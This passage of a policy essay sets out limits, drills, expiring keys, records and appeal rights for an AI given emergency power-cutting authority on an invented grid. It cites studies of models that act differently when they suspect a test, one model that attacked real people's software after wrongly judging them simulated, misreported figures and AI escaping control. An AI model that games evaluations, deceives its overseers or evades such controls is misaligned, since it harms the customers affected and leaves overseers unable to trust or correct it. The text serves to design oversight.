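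More staff would reduce the reserve. Each officer can issue three orders in ten minutes, worth 75 MW, so the reserve needed at minute ten is

600 MW − 75 MW × number of officers

Four officers would need 300 MW of reserves, and eight would need none.

Cutting off customers in groups would also help. If the operator used the same four groups of six for the cuts as for restoring power, two officers would have four decisions to make and could finish in six minutes, though the cuts would be less precise.

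If batteries give two officers enough time to issue every order, the operator could use the batteries in every shortage and would not need the AI. The AI would still have some value, because it acts fast enough to keep the batteries charged in case something else fails. But an operator that has to buy 105 MWh of storage to make its AI safe to switch off should repeat the time-budget test with the storage included.

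An operator that cannot afford reserves, staff or a tested set of groups should lower the AI's ceiling to 150 MW, the amount its two officers could replace in time. Otherwise the responsible officer may be afraid to withdraw the AI despite having the legal power to do so.

### An expiry that does not depend on the AI

The AI's authority should end on time even if the AI has crashed, has misread the clock or keeps trying to issue orders. The simplest protection is to put an end time in every order, after which the customer may draw full power again without waiting for a message. The AI or the officer should stagger these times from the start. For example, 24 orders issued in the first ten minutes of a shortage could end in four groups, at 3 hours 30, 40 and 50 minutes and 4 hours after the first order.

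New orders need a separate barrier. The gate can sign each order with a digital key, and customers' equipment checks the signature before accepting the order. The key stops working at hour 72. The AI never holds the key and only the regulator can issue another, so neither the AI nor an operator employee it has persuaded to help can extend the AI's authority.

The gate and the customers' equipment need a clock that the AI cannot change. If two clocks disagree, the gate and equipment should follow the one that ends the AI's emergency authority sooner.

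If the shortage is still serious at hour 72, the automatic end could bring back 600 MW of demand that the grid cannot supply. The officers therefore need to decide before the last half hour which cuts to continue under their own authority. At 40 decisions an hour, they should start by hour 70.

### Why cutting the AI's electricity is a poor plan

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that US authorities could not lawfully cut the power supply fast enough to stop an AI that had escaped its operator's control. They rank cutting the power last among six responses because it is the least precise and the most expensive.

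| Response | Equivalent on the invented grid |
|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the problem | The gate alerts the officer to repeated rejected orders |
| Disconnect the AI from the network or revoke its credentials | The gate stops accepting the AI's orders |
| Shut down the model | Engineers stop the AI program |
| Shut down the data centre | The data centre's staff switch off its computers |
| Compel network companies to disconnect it | The regulator or a court orders them to block its connections |
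| Cut the electricity | The grid operator disconnects the data centre |

Cutting the electricity can fail for practical reasons. The authorities first have to find the computers, and because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, the model could be in many smaller and less visible places. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic route is through the courts, and an AI that can copy itself to other computers might escape before anyone obtains an order.

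Colgan and colleagues are concerned with an AI that has escaped control. The grid operator knows where its AI runs and wants to be able to stop it, so it would avoid the search and most of the legal delay. Backup power would still be a problem, and cutting the electricity could also disable the officers' screens, the order log and other companies' programs in the same building. Factories would still have to obey the orders they had already received.

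A power switch also works only if someone realizes that the AI needs stopping. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system might give its operators false records so that nobody suspects anything. An expiring key protects against this better, because it ends the authority even when everything looks normal.

### A reversion clause for the grid operator

1. **Start.** The gate shall start the return when spare supply, calculated as if no cuts were in force, has been adequate for 30 minutes, and in any case 30 minutes before the authority expires. From then on, the AI may issue no new directives.
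2. **Steps.** Directives shall end in steps of no more than 150 MW, at least ten minutes apart. If the authority ends early, existing directives may continue for up to 30 minutes for this purpose, but never past their own end times.
3. **Withdrawal of the AI.** If the responsible officer withdraws the AI's authority during a shortage, the officer may adopt the directives in force. They keep their original end times. Directives that the officer does not adopt shall end in steps.
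4. **Correction.** Any officer may withdraw a mistaken directive with one action. The customer shall receive the withdrawal through the same channel as the directive.
5. **Fallback capacity.** While the AI holds authority, the operator shall have enough officers and reserves to replace 600 MW of cuts within ten minutes without it. If it does not, the AI's ceiling falls to the amount that they can replace.
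6. **Expiry.** Each directive shall state its end time, after which the customer needs no permission to draw full power. The gate's key shall expire with the authority, and only the regulator may renew it.
7. **Past acts.** The end of the authority does not affect anything a customer did in obeying a directive. The operator shall compensate customers, at a rate published in advance, for any cut that continued after the grid no longer needed it.
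8. **Temporary settings.** Within 24 hours of the end of the authority, the officer shall confirm in writing that staff have removed every temporary setting and every permission given to the AI for the emergency.

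## Checking that the limits hold

A delegation instrument can contain every clause suggested so far and still fail to protect customers if the software or the staff do not apply its limits. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight into audits before use, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. The grid operator should begin with an audit, because only an audit can find a faulty limit before it harms a customer.

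### Running the AI without authority

In a shadow run, the AI receives live data and writes the orders it would issue, but nobody carries them out. Controllers handle every shortage as they did before. The operator then compares the AI's orders with the controllers' decisions and passes the orders through the gate to count how many it would have blocked.

A year of this on the invented grid would cover 12 shortages and 288 proposed orders. The comparison is fair only at the start of each shortage, because once a controller cuts a factory's power, the AI is responding to the controller's cuts rather than its own. The operator can fix this by replaying each shortage in a simulator, where the AI's cuts take effect.

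Controllers should not see the AI's proposals during the run, because they might adopt them, as the specialists in Anthropic's trial adopted their agent's arguments. The AI would then seem to agree with experienced staff more often than it really does. The operator should also write down beforehand which results would stop the grant, because after a year's work people will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

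### Drilling each limit

| Limit | What staff do | The limit holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Send the gate an order that would raise total cuts from 590 to 615 MW, and another with no district | The gate blocks both and reports why |
| Route | Send a factory's equipment an order that has bypassed the gate | The equipment rejects it |
| Expiry | Let the 72 hours run out while the AI keeps proposing orders and its own clock is an hour slow | The gate forwards nothing new in the last half hour, and its key stops working at hour 72 |
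| Signature | Have the officer stay silent at each stage | Each silence has the effect that the instrument states |
| Withdrawal | Withdraw the AI four minutes into a simulated shortage, without warning the shift | Officers and reserves supply the missing cuts by the tenth minute |

The signature drill needs several parts because, under the grid's rules, some steps stop when an officer doesn't respond and others go ahead. A programmer could easily apply the wrong rule to a step, and nobody would notice as long as officers always responded.

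Staff can run the scope drills without the AI, using a short script that can send the gate thousands of forbidden orders in an hour. The withdrawal drill is slower but more valuable, because it tests people as well as software. The operator should also hold it at night and on holidays, since the UK's air traffic system failed on a public holiday. These drills are separate from the monthly ones, which use deliberately faulty orders to test whether officers notice mistakes.

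### What a run of clean drills proves

Suppose the system breaks a limit in a share p of drills, and the drills are independent of one another. The chance of n drills in a row without a breach is

(1 − p)^n

If the system has a 1 per cent chance of breaching its limits in each drill, the chance of 300 clean drills is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. An operator that sees no breach in 300 drills can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true breach rate is below about 1 per cent. For larger numbers of drills, all of them clean, dividing 3 by the number of drills gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

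| Clean drills | Highest plausible breach rate | Breaches a year at that rate, in 288 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 27 |
| 100 | 3% | 8.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 2.9 |
| 860 | 0.35% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3 |

If each drill represents one order, 300 clean drills are still compatible with almost three breaches a year. An operator that wants to rule out an average of more than one breach a year needs about 860 clean drills.

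Repeating a drill adds less evidence than it seems to. If staff run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the AI always does the same thing in the same scenario, they have only 30 independent results and can rule out only breach rates above 9.5 per cent. A single breach in 300 independent drills raises the highest plausible breach rate to about 1.6 per cent. The operator would presumably repair the fault, but the repaired system is a new one, so the count should start again from zero.

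### Models that can tell a drill from an emergency

The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves in drills as it would in real use, which is doubtful for recent models. In tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

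A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such changes by examining the model's internal activity, and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post that reports these figures, objects that the company hardly estimates how much the behaviour changes or in which direction.

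In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of one task, but in only 7 per cent when an added line stated that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version (57 against 53 per cent). The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. But if the grid operator's AI showed a similar gap, and broke limits five times as often in emergencies as in drills, 300 drills without a breach would rule out only emergency breach rates above about 5 per cent.

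Drills can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, where the agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. This may fit the Fable result, because the line added in that test also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

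The most dangerous error for a grid would be for the AI to mistake a real emergency for a drill. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

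Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed it was in a simulation. The grid operator should likewise fail an AI that proposes a forbidden cut in a drill, even if its reasoning includes the words "this is only a drill".

The gate and the expiring key work the same way whether or not the AI suspects it is being tested. Successful drills are therefore strong evidence about these two limits, but weaker evidence about the AI's own choices. This is another reason to enforce limits outside the AI.

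To test the AI itself, the operator can build drills from recordings of real shortages and run each one twice, with and without a line describing the test. If the AI's choices differ greatly between the two runs, drills are a poor guide to how it would act in an emergency. The operator can also compare the AI's choices in drills with those in real shortages. OpenAI has begun to track this kind of gap between tests and real use, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring in use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits alongside fixed tests. With only 12 shortages a year, the grid operator would learn slowly from this comparison.

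### What each order should record

Once the AI has authority, its supervisors, its customers and any court that later reviews its orders depend on the record of each order. The example below is invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 18:03:25 |
| Addressee and demand | A brewery in the northern district, to cut 25 MW |
| Legal basis | Paragraph 2 of the scope clause, under the authority that started at 17:59 |
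| Data relied on | Shortage reading from 18:03:10, the brewery's meter, and its production report from that morning |
| Reason | The brewery can pause bottling without losing a batch |
| Signatory | The responsible officer, who let the plan stand at 18:02; nobody has yet signed the order individually |
| Expiry | 19:03:25, or 21:42 if an officer signs |
| Software | Version of the AI, its instructions and the gate's settings |

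The last row is needed because an AI's behaviour depends on more than the data it reads. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, points to configurations, policies and models that can give different answers to the same input. An auditor who runs the AI again may therefore get a different order even if the operator has saved everything, so the record has to preserve what the AI read and ordered at the time.

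The AI's stated reason is the least reliable field. One common way to monitor an AI agent is to have another AI read its reasoning, but AISI found that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In the shortcut experiment, Fable 5.2 sometimes reported numbers that differed from those in its own code. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability. Software outside the AI should therefore fill in every field except the reason, and the AI should be unable to edit any of them afterwards.

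An expert whom Wilden quoted in October 2026 said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. If so, few may be ready to check that the limits hold. New York regulators have examined how the state's utilities use AI and warned of the risk in a "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

An operator can test its records with a monthly exercise. An auditor picks one order, and someone from outside the control room has a day to work out from the record alone what the AI read, what it ordered and which rule allowed it.

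The customer should receive its full record with the order, and the regulator should receive a live copy that the operator cannot delete. The public can wait a little longer, because a live list of factories on half power might help an attacker and production reports contain trade secrets. Within a day, the operator could publish the number of orders, the total cut and any breach. After 30 days, it could publish the individual orders with the trade secrets removed, so that customers could see whether a competitor had received gentler treatment.

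### The English speed camera fault

Records and drills will still miss some faults. On some English motorways, electronic signs change the speed limit to suit the traffic, and cameras catch drivers who exceed it. For at least four years, some cameras were sometimes out of sync with the signs.

The delay was about 10 seconds, according to Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding*. A driver might pass a sign showing 60 mph while the camera was still applying the previous limit of 40. Other drivers did not get enough time to slow down after the limit changed. The law firm Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* connects the fault with a 10-second grace period that should have prevented this.

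| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | National Highways, the state-owned company that runs the motorways, starts upgrading the cameras |
| 2021 | Start of the period in which it later finds about 2,650 wrong activations |
| 10 September 2025 | It tells the transport department about a fault on the M5, which came to light after a challenge to a speeding offence |
| 13 October 2025 | Ministers learn that the fault is national |
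| 17 October 2025 | National Highways tells its supplier to stop sending the police data from variable limits |
| 15 December 2025 | National Highways announces the fault |

The cameras on the affected roads recorded about 6 million activations in those four years, so roughly one in 2,300 was wrong. On average, each of the 154 cameras recorded about 17 wrong activations, or one every three months. Nobody could have noticed that rate from one camera's totals, and most drivers have no proof of what a sign showed as they passed it. Routinely comparing the signs' log with the cameras' log might have exposed the fault much earlier.

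#### How the government put it right

In *Roads Infrastructure*, Lightwood (2025), a transport minister, promised Parliament that the government would refund wrongly fined drivers and remove the points from their licences. Lightwood also ordered a search back to 2019. The government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, told drivers to do nothing until the police contacted them. In January 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a member of the House of Lords was still asking whether everyone had heard from the police and got their money back.

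The police cancelled pending cases from these cameras whether or not the fault had affected them. This released tens of thousands of people from speed awareness courses and ended thousands of fines and prosecutions. Nobody could quickly separate the good evidence from the bad, so the authorities dropped far more valid cases than faulty ones.

Ministers had known for 63 days before the announcement that the problem was national. Lightwood said the delay was meant "not to undermine public confidence in enforcement" before a solution was ready, since drivers who knew the cameras were off might have sped up. That safety concern was real, and the wrong fines had already stopped. But drivers who had been wrongly fined earlier spent those two months with points on their licences, without knowing they could challenge them.

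The repair took much longer than the announcement implied. National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) described a data check that would prevent further wrong prosecutions. Ten months later, ministers still could not say when the problem would be solved (Ames, *Speed camera go-slow continues*, 2026). In November 2026 the Home Office withdrew its approval of this type of camera, so none of the 154 could be used to catch speeding drivers (Jervis, *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*, 2026).

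#### The review

The Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026) examined how the fault arose, whether anyone had missed a chance to find it and how the company had responded. Its terms of reference excluded findings on liability or blame. The lead reviewer, Tracey Westall, was a non-executive director of the department, which limited the review's independence when ministers' own handling was in dispute.

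Ames (2026) reports in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* that the review came out on 17 November 2026 and identified ten missed opportunities to deal with the problem. Ames, a persistent critic of National Highways, quotes a Daily Mail report that ministers had held the review since July.

In a similar case in Ireland, faults in two fixed cameras invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences (Cunningham, 2026, *C&AG*), which suggests that such faults are not unusual.

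The English fault was easier to sort out than an AI's mistakes would be, because speed cameras are fixed automation. Once investigators had the right times, they could check each case against the limit in force. No such check could settle whether an AI should have cut the brewery or the paper mill, so the operator would have to look for orders that relied on wrong data or broke a rule.

### What people who receive orders need

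#### Notice

Drivers could not challenge a fault they did not know about. Each of the AI's orders should therefore state that an AI issued it, which data it relied on and how to appeal. If the operator finds a fault that may have affected past orders, it should tell customers within a day, even if it hasn't fixed the fault yet. Some customers might then refuse valid orders, just as ministers feared drivers would speed. Naming the faulty meter and the dates would reduce that risk, because most customers could see that their own orders were unaffected.

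#### A fast human appeal

A customer can already refuse an order that is dangerous, impossible or plainly outside the AI's authority. An appeal is for a customer that can obey but thinks the order is wrong, for example because its meter reading is out of date. The customer should keep obeying until the appeal is decided, or customers would appeal just to escape a cut.

An appeal has to be decided while the decision can still help the customer. A court is far too slow, as the Campbell case showed. If six of the 24 customers appeal and each case takes ten minutes, one person can decide them all in an hour, and two people can do it in half an hour. The officers who review the AI's orders should not decide appeals, because they have no time and would be judging their own work. If nobody decides an appeal within an hour, the order should end for that customer and the AI should find the power elsewhere.

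#### Correction of everyone affected

One successful challenge on the M5 led to a search for every wrong activation. The operator should have a duty to search in the same way. If a customer proves that a meter was faulty, staff should search the register for all orders that relied on that meter, or on others with the same software, and correct them without waiting for more appeals. These searches are the main practical reason to record the data behind each order. Customers should also be able to look up their own orders, because they may never get a call.

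#### Compensation

Refunding the fine may not make up for a higher insurance premium or a job that a driver lost because of the points. Likewise, a fixed payment for lost production may not cover the whole loss. If a wrong order cuts a factory's supply by 25 MW for four hours, the factory goes without 100 MWh. At an invented rate of $500 per MWh, it would receive $50,000 automatically, and it should be able to claim more if it can prove a larger loss, such as a ruined batch.

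### Who is liable

In the English speeding cases, National Highways operated the cameras, a supplier sent the data, the police decided what action to take, and the Home Office had approved the equipment. Because refunds were promised, drivers did not first have to establish which organization was at fault.

A wrong order on the grid could be caused by the AI's developer, the maker of a meter, the officer or a customer that misreported its production. The software owns nothing, so it cannot pay damages. The law on the others' liability varies by country and often leaves gaps. The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024), for example, treats software as a product but compensates only individuals, so a company that lost production could not claim under it.

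The instrument should make the operator pay first, whether or not it was careless. The operator chose the AI, holds the records and can buy insurance, while a customer has no way to investigate the AI. The operator can recover the money from the developer or the meter's maker under its contracts with them. If the law gives the operator immunity for emergency cuts, the instrument should state that the operator will pay anyway. A customer whose own false report caused the order should receive nothing.

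An operator that must pay for every wrong order may hesitate to use the AI in a real emergency. Insurance or a cap on total payments would reduce that hesitation, but a low cap would shift the cost back to customers. The responsible officer should be personally liable only for deliberate wrongdoing, such as confirming a shortage that the officer knows does not exist.

### A checklist for judging a delegation instrument

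The table can be used for any grant of emergency authority to an AI. A grant that fails on enforcement, expiry or fallback should not go ahead, because those limits have to work even when everyone in the control room is wrong. A weakness on another point may only require a smaller grant.

| Item | The instrument passes if |
|---|---|
| Need | Exercises show that neither people nor a fixed rule can do the job in time |
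| Legal power | The law clearly allows software to issue these orders |
| Responsible officer | A named person has accepted the role in writing and can withdraw the AI without giving a reason |
| Priority | No one ever has to choose between two orders from the same body |
| Trigger | Independent measurements and a human confirmation start the authority, and the AI cannot alter the readings |
| Scope | The instrument lists the permitted orders and sets numerical limits on size, speed, area and total burden |
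| Enforcement | A separate system, which the AI cannot change, blocks every forbidden order in drills |
| Signature | The staff on duty have time for every review, and the text states what silence means at each stage |
| Expiry | Each order, the authority and the emergency all end without anyone having to act |
| Renewal | An outside body must agree, using new evidence, and the total term has a fixed maximum |
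| Fallback | Staff have taken over in the middle of an unannounced drill without exceeding the time limit |
| Drills | Staff have drilled every limit on the current software, often enough to support a stated breach rate |
| Test awareness | The AI behaves the same in paired drills with and without a description of the test |
| Records | An outsider can reconstruct any order within a day |
| Appeal | A person outside the control room decides while the order is still in force |
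| Correction | One proven fault starts a search for everyone affected, who hear of it within a day |
| Compensation | The operator pays at a published rate, and the recipient does not have to prove who was at fault |
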